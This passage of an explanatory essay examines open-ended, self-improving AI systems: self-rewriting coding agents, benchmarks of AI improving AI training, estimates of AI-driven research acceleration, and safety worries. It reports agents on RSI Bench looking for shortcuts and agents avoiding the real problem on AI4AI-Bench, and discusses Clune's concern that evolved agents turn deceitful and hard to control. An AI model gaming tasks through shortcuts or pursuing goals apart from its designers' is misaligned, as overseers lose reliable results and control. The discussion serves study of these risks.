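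The narrower point about tests still holds. The developers built these models using a score other than the number of judges fooled, one that was informative from the beginning and happened to lead towards the test. Taking random networks and keeping those that fooled the most judges would have failed for the same reason as the bacteria.

The models also had something to copy. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the Picbreeder skull in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They trained a network by gradient descent to reproduce the image, giving it the correct value for every pixel. It succeeded, although Woolley and Stanley's aimed evolution had failed in all 20 runs. Kumar and colleagues compare the original skull network to a human brain, and the copy to a language model trained on human writing. In both cases, an aimed process reproduced what an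 open-ended process had discovered.

In the original network, the same part produced both sides of the skull, so changing one connection might open the mouth or make an eye wink. In the copy, such changes distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar internal disorder, which could make them worse at extending ideas into areas where little has been written. Their evidence from language models is much weaker. For example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such signs can fade as models grow.

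It is also unclear how much of the disorder comes from having a target. The two skull networks also differed in learning method, and the original grew from a small network while the copy started at full size. Woolley and Stanley kept the method the same, and their runs with a target still needed networks several times larger than the originals for the simplest images, which suggests the target matters. But the skull that Earle and colleagues' AI bred without a target was less orderly than the human-bred one. And although Clune reports that novelty search produces smaller networks, he and his colleagues found that those networks did not adapt to new tasks any faster.

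Defenders of open-ended search can still argue that language models depend on it, because the models learn from text that human culture produced. Nobody planned science, law and literature as training data, and each generation built on whatever the last had found interesting. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that such models are meant to be general but don't explore, since they learn from data that people have already collected. The tools behind language models were also first developed for other purposes. Google's researchers introduced the transformer for machine translation, and the chips used for training descend from ones that companies built for video games.

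This defence is historically correct, but it can be applied too broadly. Everything engineers make depends on human culture, so if that dependence made every success of aimed search a success for open-endedness, no result could count against open-endedness. The comparison should depend on what a new generator has to do for itself. One that starts from human text can use the results of that long search and aim at what remains. Clune himself makes an exception for targets a short distance away, and human text has made the distance much shorter than it looked in 2019.

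It is unclear how far this shortcut can lead beyond what people have written. Jiang and colleagues argue that any fixed collection of text is incomplete and goes out of date, so a model must find new data to keep becoming more general. Some systems already combine the two approaches. AlphaEvolve, for example, took its ideas from a language model and aimed at a score, but also kept a population of earlier programs to branch from. A generator that started without any human text would have to make the early discoveries itself, and the only precedent for that is evolution.

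## Do self-improving AI systems built so far run open-endedly?

The best-known self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026 use a language model to rewrite programs, as AlphaEvolve does, but they rewrite their own code. Their designers call them open-ended, mainly because they keep old versions in an archive and can return to them. But people chose the tests that guide the search and the number of rounds it runs, and nobody has shown that any of these systems would keep producing new and useful things indefinitely.

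### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this about real AI systems. A new testing tool, for example, might help one coding agent and hinder another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with an experiment, in which the system changes its code and then tries the new version on programming problems.

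The system is a coding agent, meaning a language model together with the code that lets it work on a computer. The first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each iteration works as follows:

1. **Pick a parent.** The archive starts with only the first agent. Agents with high scores are more likely to become parents, and agents that already have many working children are less likely to.
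2. **Propose a change.** The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and suggests a feature that might have helped.
3. **Rewrite the code.** The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test the child.** The child tries 10 problems. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to larger tests.
5. **Store it.** Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

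The rule for picking parents matters because it sends the search back to agents with few children. In a simplified version, an agent's chance of being picked is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent with a score of 40 and three children has a weight of 10. An agent with a score of 30 and no children has a weight of 30, so the lower-scoring agent is three times as likely to be picked.

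Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from open-source software, the run took about two weeks and raised the score from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole, make several attempts at a problem, and use another model to choose the best one.

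The SWE-bench figures mean less now than in 2025. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Memorised answers can't fully explain the increase, since the first and last agents used the same language model, but better tools may have helped the model use what it remembered.

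Polyglot is the better check because its problems are less likely to be in the training data. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 problems used during the search, 7 points more than on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so the smaller set was probably no easier. Selection had inflated the best agent's score, because the search had partly found an agent that suited those 50 problems.

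Most of the gain was real, however, because the new code also worked in other settings. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent's code scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved code scored 59.5 per cent. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot improved only slightly on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent against the original agent's 20.0 per cent.

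Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When the first agent did all the rewriting, scores rose early and then levelled off, which suggests that the later agents had become better at improving agents. When the system kept no archive and always rewrote its latest working version, one bad change made further progress harder. In the full SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, but their descendants went on to beat every earlier agent. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both. But on 60 problems, chance alone typically moves a score by about six points, so those two agents may not really have been worse.

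The system could not change its language model, benchmark, archive or rule for picking parents. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether a longer run would have kept improving. They also acknowledge that the system was tied to a single objective, and suggest that the tasks should evolve along with the agents, as in "true open-ended processes". One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changes the rule for picking parents instead. It judges an agent by all the agents descended from it, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

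### Hyperagents and the editable improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at improving itself. This is reasonable for a coding agent, because rewriting its own code is a programming task, but an agent that got better at writing poetry would be no better at rewriting its code. Step 2 is also constrained, because the instructions for each change come from a procedure that people wrote for coding agents.

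*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including itself. The archive and the choice of parents work much as before. At the start, the meta agent receives the code, the earlier test results and the number of iterations left before the run ends.

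On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.267 in 80 iterations, a gain similar to the original system's. Other tests were outside coding. In paper review, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In robotics, it had to write a reward function, the scoring rule from which a simulated four-legged robot learns by trial and error. The table gives scores on test tasks that the search had not used. For the five systems that search, each score is the median of five runs of 100 iterations.

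| | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent, before any search** | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| **Hyperagents** | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| **Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent** | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| **Hyperagents without an archive** | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| **Original Darwin Gödel Machine** | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand** | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| **Solution designed by people** | 0.630 | 0.348 |

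The scores of zero for paper review are misleading. Zhang and colleagues point out that the first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. A later agent that accepted 94 per cent of papers was right about 52 per cent of the time, so an agent can score about half marks with correctly formatted answers and hardly any judgement. Judgement therefore improved by nearer 20 points than 71. The two reduced versions of the system scored zero because a typical run never fixed the format, so their scores are little evidence of how well they could review papers.

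The robot results are better evidence that both parts matter. During the search, agents wrote rewards for walking forward, but in the final test they had to write rewards that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The full system's rewards nearly always trained the robot to jump, while those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often trained it only to stand tall. The full system did significantly better than either reduced version, but its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine could be due to chance.

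Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a hyperagent had learned something general about how to improve. They took hyperagents from the runs on reviewing and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, the part that makes the improvements, and let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations. The best of these scored 0.630, compared with 0.0 when the original meta agent did the same work. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620 and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. In the earlier runs, the meta agents had built a record of scores and a memory of what had worked.

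A longer experiment gave less reason to expect such gains to compound. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that is not statistically significant. Experience from other tasks seems to give a hyperagent a head start, but there is no good evidence that it raises the level at which progress slows.

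In a paper on coding agents that evolve an optimiser, Yu and colleagues call Hyperagents and a related system "fully open-ended". The Hyperagents paper claims less. It says that its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement" and that the system could not change the language model, the tasks, the scoring method or, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents. The developers have also tried letting the system edit that last rule, with preliminary success. But open-endedness concerns what a program goes on to produce, not how much of its code it can edit, and a program that could rewrite all of its code might still stop producing anything new.

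### Agents that share what they learn

In both of these systems, each child has one parent, so an improvement discovered in one branch of the family tree does not reach the others. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction, since there is no reason for software to inherit only from its ancestors. The system picks two parents at a time and pools the code changes each has made, along with the logs of a problem each failed to solve. Both parents then use the pooled material to rewrite themselves.

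The choice of parents includes an explicit measure of novelty. Each agent has a record of which test problems it solves. The distance between two agents is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their records, so two agents that each solve four problems, two of them in common, are 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 apart. As in novelty search, an agent's novelty is its average distance from its nearest neighbours (here four), and the system ranks agents by

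score = success rate × √novelty

An agent that solves 50 per cent of the problems with a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40 per cent with a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and ranks higher.

The system scored 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, against 56.7 per cent for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3 and 68.3 per cent. The system started at 20.0 per cent on SWE-bench, but Weng and colleagues switched to a stronger language model for the last third of that run, so the improvement reflects both better code and a better model. The 14-point lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is more reliable because they made the same switch in both systems. They also compare their result with the 71.8 per cent scored by the best human-designed framework, but that framework ran on a different company's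 model.

Under this measure of novelty, the system can look for new ways of passing a test only while its agents still fail parts of it. If every agent solved every problem, their records would be identical, every novelty would be zero, and the formula would rank all agents equally.

### What guides these systems and what stops them

Unlike the other three, AlphaEvolve does not modify its own code. However, in 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one operation in the training of Gemini, the model family it runs on, 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. This is a self-improvement loop of a kind, but people chose which operation to speed up and applied the result.

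| System | What guides the search | What ends the run | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Darwin Gödel Machine** | Benchmark score, with a preference for agents that have few children | 80 iterations | Language model, problems, archive, rule for picking parents |
| **Hyperagents** | Score on the tasks, with the same preference | 50 to 200 iterations | Language model, tasks, scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents |
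| **Group-Evolving Agents** | Success rate and novelty | 20 or 30 iterations | Problems, rule for picking parents, schedule for switching models |
| **AlphaEvolve on games** | How little an opponent could gain against the algorithm | The search budget | Language model, four training games, scoring, the rest of the algorithm |

So these systems fit neither of the types that Clune contrasted in 2019. Like MAML and DiscoRL, they try to raise a score, with no threshold that counts as success. Each keeps a population of earlier versions, as an open-ended search would, but works on a fixed set of problems. If a system reached a perfect score on its benchmark, the search would have little left to do, even if it kept running.

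The runs are also too short to show much about open-endedness. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced about six agents a day in its two-week run on SWE-bench. Even POET's far longer runs left doubts about whether it would have kept producing new things.

As a remedy, Hyperagents suggests letting the system generate new tasks as it improves, as POET and OMNI-EPIC do. This would make progress harder to measure. Researchers can tell that a coding agent has improved because its first and last versions face the same problems. If the problems changed, a rising score might only mean that they had become easier, so researchers would still need a separate, fixed test.

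### How good are AI agents at improving AI?

The three self-rewriting systems improved the code around a language model but did not train a new model. This limits how much they can improve, so it matters whether AI agents can also improve the training process.

In December 2026, Scale AI released RSI Bench, a benchmark for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better successor. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, such as choosing training data and designing network layouts. In each task, an agent receives a working solution and has up to 12 hours on a fast graphics processor to improve it. A hidden test then measures how much of the gap to a perfect score the agent has closed. If the original solves 11 per cent of problems and the agent's version solves 74 per cent, the agent has closed 63 of the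 89 missing percentage points, or 71 per cent of the gap.

The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 per cent of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4 per cent. No model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on tasks from pre-training, the first phase in which a language model learns from text. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They blame the agents' behaviour as well as their technical ability, because agents tested the wrong ideas, looked for shortcuts and often stopped early. An attempt ends when the agent decides it is finished or time runs out, so some agents lost points by judging badly when to stop.

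The agents are probably better than the pre-training figure suggests. Yi and Gosai acknowledge that a perfect score may be impossible. No language model can predict every word of a text, for instance, so its loss can't fall to zero. Cutting the loss from 3.0 to 2.8 would close only 7 per cent of the gap to zero, but developers might be very pleased with it. The scores are also rising fast. GPT-6 Astra, which came out about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9 per cent.

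In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked more narrowly at training algorithms, because a better algorithm can benefit every later model. They gave agents ten research projects with working code and four hours to improve how each one trains its model. They then ran the new code from scratch, without the agent. On their scale, the existing algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.0. The average score was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the existing algorithm to a perfect score. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent made things worse or produced nothing usable.

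Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 avoided the real problem by adjusting only how the training ran, such as its length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learned and scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the choice alone doesn't explain the whole difference. The share of models that attempted these changes rose from 8 to 64 per cent when they had a larger allowance for reasoning.

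A perfect score can be less useful than it sounds. One project trained a model by trial and error to solve board puzzles. Several agents instead wrote a program to work out the best moves and trained the model to copy it, which solved every test puzzle. This method is sensible, but it only works where somebody can write such a program. It would not improve trial-and-error training on problems without known solutions, which is where a self-improving system would need that improvement.

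### Acceleration inside the companies

Several companies now pursue self-improving AI, including Clune's Recursive Superintelligence. Three of the five researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine had positions at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. Hyperagents came from Meta, and AlphaEvolve from Google DeepMind. Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build their successors and has let outsiders examine how much difference this makes.

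METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

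The public evidence for the estimate is weaker than the estimate's prominence suggests. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. It also mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. That evidence may well support a stronger conclusion, as Mowshowitz believes, but readers outside Anthropic can't check it.

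A doubling of progress may be compatible with benchmarks in which agents barely improve pre-training, because the two settings differ. The benchmarks test an agent working alone for a few hours on one processor, while Anthropic's researchers direct many agents, use unreleased models, have far more computing power and can throw away bad ideas. METR reported that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's researchers told METR of signs that this could change soon. For now, the fastest known self-improvement loop includes people, who decide what to try, what to keep and when to train the next model.

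Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, argues that AI must be speeding up these researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reasons in three steps:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in computing power, algorithms must contribute three. Allowing for other causes, Cotra assumes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast.
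2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the experiments do not grow faster, the work has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which gives a factor of four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the factor needed today is higher still, perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, though such self-reports are weak evidence. The second step also depends heavily on how much researchers' work is assumed to matter relative to experiments. If it mattered twice as much, the factor would be between about 3 and 5, and if it mattered half as much, between 8 and 27.

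## What is gained by running on past human-level ability?

Suppose an AI-generating algorithm has produced an AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The algorithm's owners could switch it off and put the AI to work, or keep paying to run the algorithm. The most ambitious argument for continuing is that AI far beyond human ability has to be open-ended.

### From superhuman ability to endless discovery

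Hughes and colleagues make this argument in roughly four steps:

1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People gain knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a superhuman AI must be able to find things that no human has found.
3. Training on a fixed collection of data, however large, is unlikely to give it this ability.
4. It must therefore keep producing ideas of its own, testing them against evidence and learning from the results.

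The second step does not fully support the conclusion. A Go program that stopped learning years ago can still beat every professional. Similarly, a system that made a thousand discoveries beyond any human's reach would be superhuman even if it then stopped making them. Endless discovery is necessary only if the AI has to keep pace with the continuing discoveries of humanity as a whole, which is a much higher standard than outdoing any one person.

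Hughes and colleagues accept that a sufficient dataset could exist, since any superhuman AI will have learned from some total body of data, but they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. To learn how to discover things, a model would need examples of discovery as it happens, including the false starts, and people seldom record these fully. What counts as new also depends on what the system has already produced and what its observers already know, so the useful data changes as the system learns. They compare gathering data as the system learns to the scientific method, in which each experiment adds to the knowledge used to choose the next one.

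Jiang and colleagues also think that fixed data is not enough. They give the example of a virtual assistant, which would soon know nothing about new products, events and slang. They also claim that an AI that keeps becoming more general will eventually overtake any AI that does not. This does not follow from their own definition, under which the more general AI must at least match its rival on everything the rival can do. Endless learning meets that condition only if it is broad enough to cover all the rival's abilities. An AI that learned a new board game every day forever would never overtake a fixed one that could translate poetry.

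### New theorems from set problems

Mathematics provided a test of the argument in October 2026, when OpenAI published work by an unreleased model on 372 open problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had posed about 4,000 problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026).

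One of the problems concerns equations such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of this kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The corresponding question for fractions had stayed open because an obstacle blocked the obvious approach. The model settled it with a proof that avoids the obstacle.

So an AI can find what no human has found without inventing its own problems. This refutes the strongest version of the argument, that superhuman discovery requires a system that sets its own direction. Hughes and colleagues could reply in three ways.

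The first reply is that mathematics is only one field, and superhuman AI has to be broad. Those who make it already accept that AlphaGo was superhuman within Go. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, and 42 per cent of the results came with complete proofs that the program Lean can verify. There is no such quick and definite check for a new school curriculum or a new treatment for depression. This is a fair reply, though the release covered most broad areas of mathematics, so the model's ability is much less narrow than AlphaGo's.

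They could also say that the model did not learn from fixed data. Developers usually train such models partly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so some of the training data probably came from the model's own attempts. That would support the fourth step, but it would not justify leaving a generator running, because people still choose the goal of this training and decide when to stop.

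The third reply is that the mathematicians supplied the open-endedness. An open problem often comes from decades of work in which people decided what was worth asking. The model also built on its own results. For example, its proof about fractions relies on two other new theorems from the same release. Such dependence can spread errors, and OpenAI had to withdraw three manuscripts after a sign error in one invalidated a construction that two others used. On this view, people and the model together form an open-ended system. That is plausible, but it also means that the AI's part of the system can consist of separate runs with definite targets.

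Even if superhuman AI must be open-ended, that doesn't settle whether the algorithm that generates it should keep running. The algorithm could stop after producing an AI that continues to make discoveries on its own.

### An agent that should never stop learning

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) appears to give a more general reason not to stop. It proves that a certain kind of agent, however large, does worse than it could if it ever stops learning.

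The theorem rests on the idea that the world is always bigger than the agent. If a delivery robot can store only one street map and moves between cities, it does better to keep replacing the map than to keep a single map that averages all the cities. Lewandowski and colleagues ensure that the agent always has this kind of limitation by treating it as a finite part of an unbounded world. Their example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. These rules can carry out any computation, so a patch of the grid could in principle contain a learning agent.

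The theorem also requires the agent to have an unusual goal, called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, and K(future | past) is the length when the program can also use the agent's past behaviour. The score is high when the future behaviour is complicated but the past makes it much easier to predict. Lewandowski and colleagues note that this resembles the novelty and learnability in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness.

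Nobody can compute K in general, so the score is based on prediction errors. One copy of the agent's predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and the score is the difference between their total squared errors. Suppose the frozen copy's squared errors over three steps are 4, 9 and 16, and the learning copy's are 4, 1 and 1. The score is 29 − 6 = 23. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies make the same errors and the score is zero. If the agent stops changing how it chooses its actions, its behaviour becomes regular enough for the predictor to learn, and the score falls.

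The result therefore follows almost directly from the choice of goal. An agent rewarded for learning loses its reward when it stops learning, whereas an agent whose goal is to play perfect noughts and crosses loses nothing by stopping once it can. The delivery robot is a better argument for continued learning than the theorem, but it applies to a product that has to cope with a changing world and gives no reason to keep searching for new kinds of AI.

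The experiment also illustrates how little endless learning may produce. Lewandowski and colleagues tested agents that observed only their own actions. Ordinary deep networks soon failed to produce behaviour with any predictable structure. Deep linear networks, a simpler kind, kept their score up and did better with more layers. Their actions formed a slowly changing wave, which the predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. The wave met the goal but had no other use, though the researchers speculate that an agent able to sustain such learning could also learn other tasks.

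### Many kinds of mind

Clune argues that having more than one general AI could help scientists understand intelligence. Psychologists know only one species with human-level intelligence, just as biologists can study only one history of life. AI-generating algorithms might produce a wide range of intelligent beings, some with cultures unlike any on Earth. Scientists could compare them to learn which features every mind needs and which are accidents of human evolution. Clune also expects a variety of minds to make more discoveries than a single one would, and he describes meeting them as the ultimate form of cultural travel.

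An open-ended run could produce a wide variety of agents. Clune imagines a version of POET with water worlds, deserts and mountains, each with agents suited to it. Later agents could reuse what earlier ones had discovered, which would save a great deal of computation.

But Clune expects the different minds to come from different runs or different types of generator, and those runs could stop. Separate runs would also be better for answering some of his questions, such as how likely intelligence is to emerge under given conditions. If three of ten independent runs produced general AI within the same budget, researchers could estimate the chance at roughly 30 per cent. A hundred minds from one endless run would not support such an estimate, because they might all descend from a single lucky event. Clune also suggests building generators that look for new kinds of general AI, and each of these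 could stop when it found one.

The choice of stopping test matters more here than whether the generator stops. A test based on imitating humans would select for minds that resemble ours, when the purpose is to find ones that don't. But a very alien mind might be unable to communicate with people. Clune replies that if it were truly general, it and we could presumably learn to understand each other, but he does not show this.

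### Paying for another month

The first argument for stopping is that continuing the search uses computing power. Clune accepts that many branches of an open-ended search may be dead ends, and once human-level AI exists, every processor used for the search could be running that AI instead.

The mathematics release gives some idea of how productive the second use can be. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost about the same, OpenAI spent roughly $1,100 to $11,000 for every problem on which the model made progress. A few results cost more. OpenAI said its standard procedure did not produce its theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. Even so, searching for a better model would have to offer a large expected gain to compete with giving the existing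 one more problems.

Searches also tend to yield less as they go on, as the Adaptive Agent and the first version of POET did. Hughes and colleagues say that with ten times the computing power, the Adaptive Agent would almost certainly no longer be open-ended. Running either system longer would be a waste unless its owners first paid people to design a richer world.

Suppose each further month of searching costs an algorithm's owner $100 million. The chance of finding an improvement worth $1 billion is 20 per cent in the first month and halves each month after that. The expected gains for the first three months are $200 million, $100 million and $50 million, so the first month is worth paying for, the second breaks even on average and the third loses money on average.

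Real owners would not know those chances. The better an open-ended generator works, the harder it is to forecast what another month will produce, and a stalled search may recover, as POET's did with the kneeling walker. This uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about stopping early, but it cannot justify unlimited spending, since owners would face the same uncertainty about a search that will never find anything again.

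### Novelty that nobody needs

A generator can also keep finding new but useless things. Hughes and colleagues, who favour open-endedness, warn that in a domain as broad as mathematics or proteins, a system may end up producing obscure theorems and useless proteins. Such a system might still be open-ended by their definition.

The October results show that usefulness is hard to judge early. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of the zeta theorem as "none". The theorem removes chance from some algorithms, but the versions that use chance are already fast. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. One is a method for computing Fourier transforms, a basic tool of signal processing, which Aaronson does not expect anyone to deploy soon. Yet Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas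 could do many things with them, some of practical value. Mathematics has usually become useful this way, so the lack of an application within a few weeks is poor evidence that the work was wasted.

The condition that people understand the ideas is hard to meet. If an expert needed a week to absorb each of the 722 manuscripts, getting through the release would take about fourteen years. A generator that ran without pause would add manuscripts faster than people could read them. Aaronson mentions the option of leaving the understanding to AI too, but wants to keep human understanding at the centre. Beyond some rate of output, people who share that aim would gain more from a pause than from more theorems.

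The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson compares this to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had wanted all those strange identities. The complaint is weak against OpenAI's model, because the model answered questions that mathematicians had left open, but it would be stronger against a generator that wrote its own questions.

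### Can a filter keep the search relevant?

The usual remedy is to add a component that assesses what people would find new and worth learning, and steers the search towards it. OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to do this. Hughes and colleagues call such a component a proxy observer. Earlier systems used simple measures such as prediction error, which cannot distinguish an important surprise from a trivial one.

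A filter of this kind would remove many of the useless proteins, but what interests people is not always what they need. The zeta theorem would pass any filter based on what interests mathematicians, but a filter based on practical need would probably have rejected it, along with much of the pure mathematics that later turned out to be useful. The designers have to decide how much apparently useless work to allow, and they can't get that answer from a language model trained on human opinions.

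Steering a system can also conflict with letting it surprise people. Hughes and colleagues want a system that follows directions and also shows people unexpected, possibly important findings. They consider it an open problem to direct such a system effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended. People could guide it as it runs, as visitors did on Picbreeder, but then the search can go only as fast as they can judge its output.

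Other remedies restrict where the problems come from. Clune suggests keeping all environments within a simulator that follows our laws of physics, so that skills learned there are more likely to be useful in the real world. Hughes and colleagues suggest drawing problems from the internet, where people keep adding new tasks that matter to them. Both restrictions make the generator less likely to spend years producing puzzles with no connection to human life, though neither guarantees usefulness.

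OpenAI took a simpler approach in mathematics and had people supply the problems. This keeps the work relevant for as long as the supply lasts. Leech and colleagues count 90 results from one AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems, so a single release dealt with nearly a fifth of the list. The remaining problems are probably harder, and mathematicians will add new ones. But if AI comes to answer good questions faster than people can think of them, a generator that invents worthwhile problems would be much more valuable than it is today.

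## Is a generator that stops safer?

A generator that invents worthwhile problems could still be dangerous to run. Clune wrote in 2019 that research on AI-generating algorithms is more dangerous than building AI by hand. How much it would help to stop the generator at a set level of ability depends on the danger in question and on what people do afterwards with the AI it produces.

### What worried Clune

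Clune's largest concern was a sudden jump in ability. A generator might run for years on a great deal of computing power and produce little of interest, then produce general AI with the same amount of computing once someone added a missing ingredient. He thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first. But he thought it far more plausible with a generator than with AI built piece by piece that a scientist could start an experiment, go to bed and wake up to find a new mind, as in science fiction.

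He also worried that if researchers copied the harsher side of evolution, agents might become violent, jealous or deceitful because those traits helped them win in their simulated world. The researchers might not notice that their rules rewarded such behaviour. If ruthless competition were a faster route to general AI, or people merely believed it was, somebody would have a reason to use it despite the risk.

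A generator would probably also produce a large black box. People who assemble a machine from parts know roughly what each part is for, but nobody would know this about a machine built by a search. Clune admitted that ordinary neural networks are already so hard to understand that the difference may not matter. He wrote that safety depends most on how well people understand an AI around the time it becomes very powerful.

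Stopping the generator would help most with the black-box problem, because people would have time to study the product before they used it or built anything stronger. It would not prevent a jump or improve values that competition had already shaped.

### Suffering on the way to general AI

Clune's fourth concern was that a generator modelled on evolution might make its simulated creatures suffer, as evolution caused untold suffering in animals on the way to human intelligence. He argued that a simulation of a human brain and body, exact to the last particle, would probably feel what the original feels, so he saw no good reason to rule out feelings in complex artificial agents. He asked whether researchers should ban algorithms that cause such suffering or weigh it against the benefits of general AI, and left the question open.

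We can learn little about simpler agents from the thought experiment, and nobody thinks POET's two-legged walkers feel pain when they fall over. But if later agents did feel pain, the number affected would be large. With 20 active courses, POET tests about 10,000 slightly different networks in each round of training, or roughly 250 million over its longest runs. A generator of the same design with agents as complex as mice would create about as many short-lived agents in runs of that length.

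Most of this suffering would happen before the generator reached its target, so a halt could not prevent it. Starting from human text might prevent it, since the generator could then skip the animal stages. A halt matters more after general AI exists, because an open-ended run would keep creating agents as complex as people, which are the most likely to have feelings. But switching off a population that can feel is also a moral decision. Saving the agents' states would at least make it possible to resume the run later.

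A human-imitation test would make it harder to tell whether the product has feelings. The test favours products that talk about pain as people do, whether or not they feel any, so a product's statements about its own feelings would be almost worthless as evidence.

### Control and creativity

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain why the products of an open-ended search are hard to control. They distinguish what the designers want, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents want. In an ordinary search, the reward reflects what the designers want fairly directly. An open-ended search rewards something indirect, such as survival or novelty, because the designers hope that intelligence will follow.

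Evolution shows the gap between the last two. It selected for survival and reproduction, and produced creatures that want food and sex. Those desires served reproduction well enough for a long time, but people now use birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

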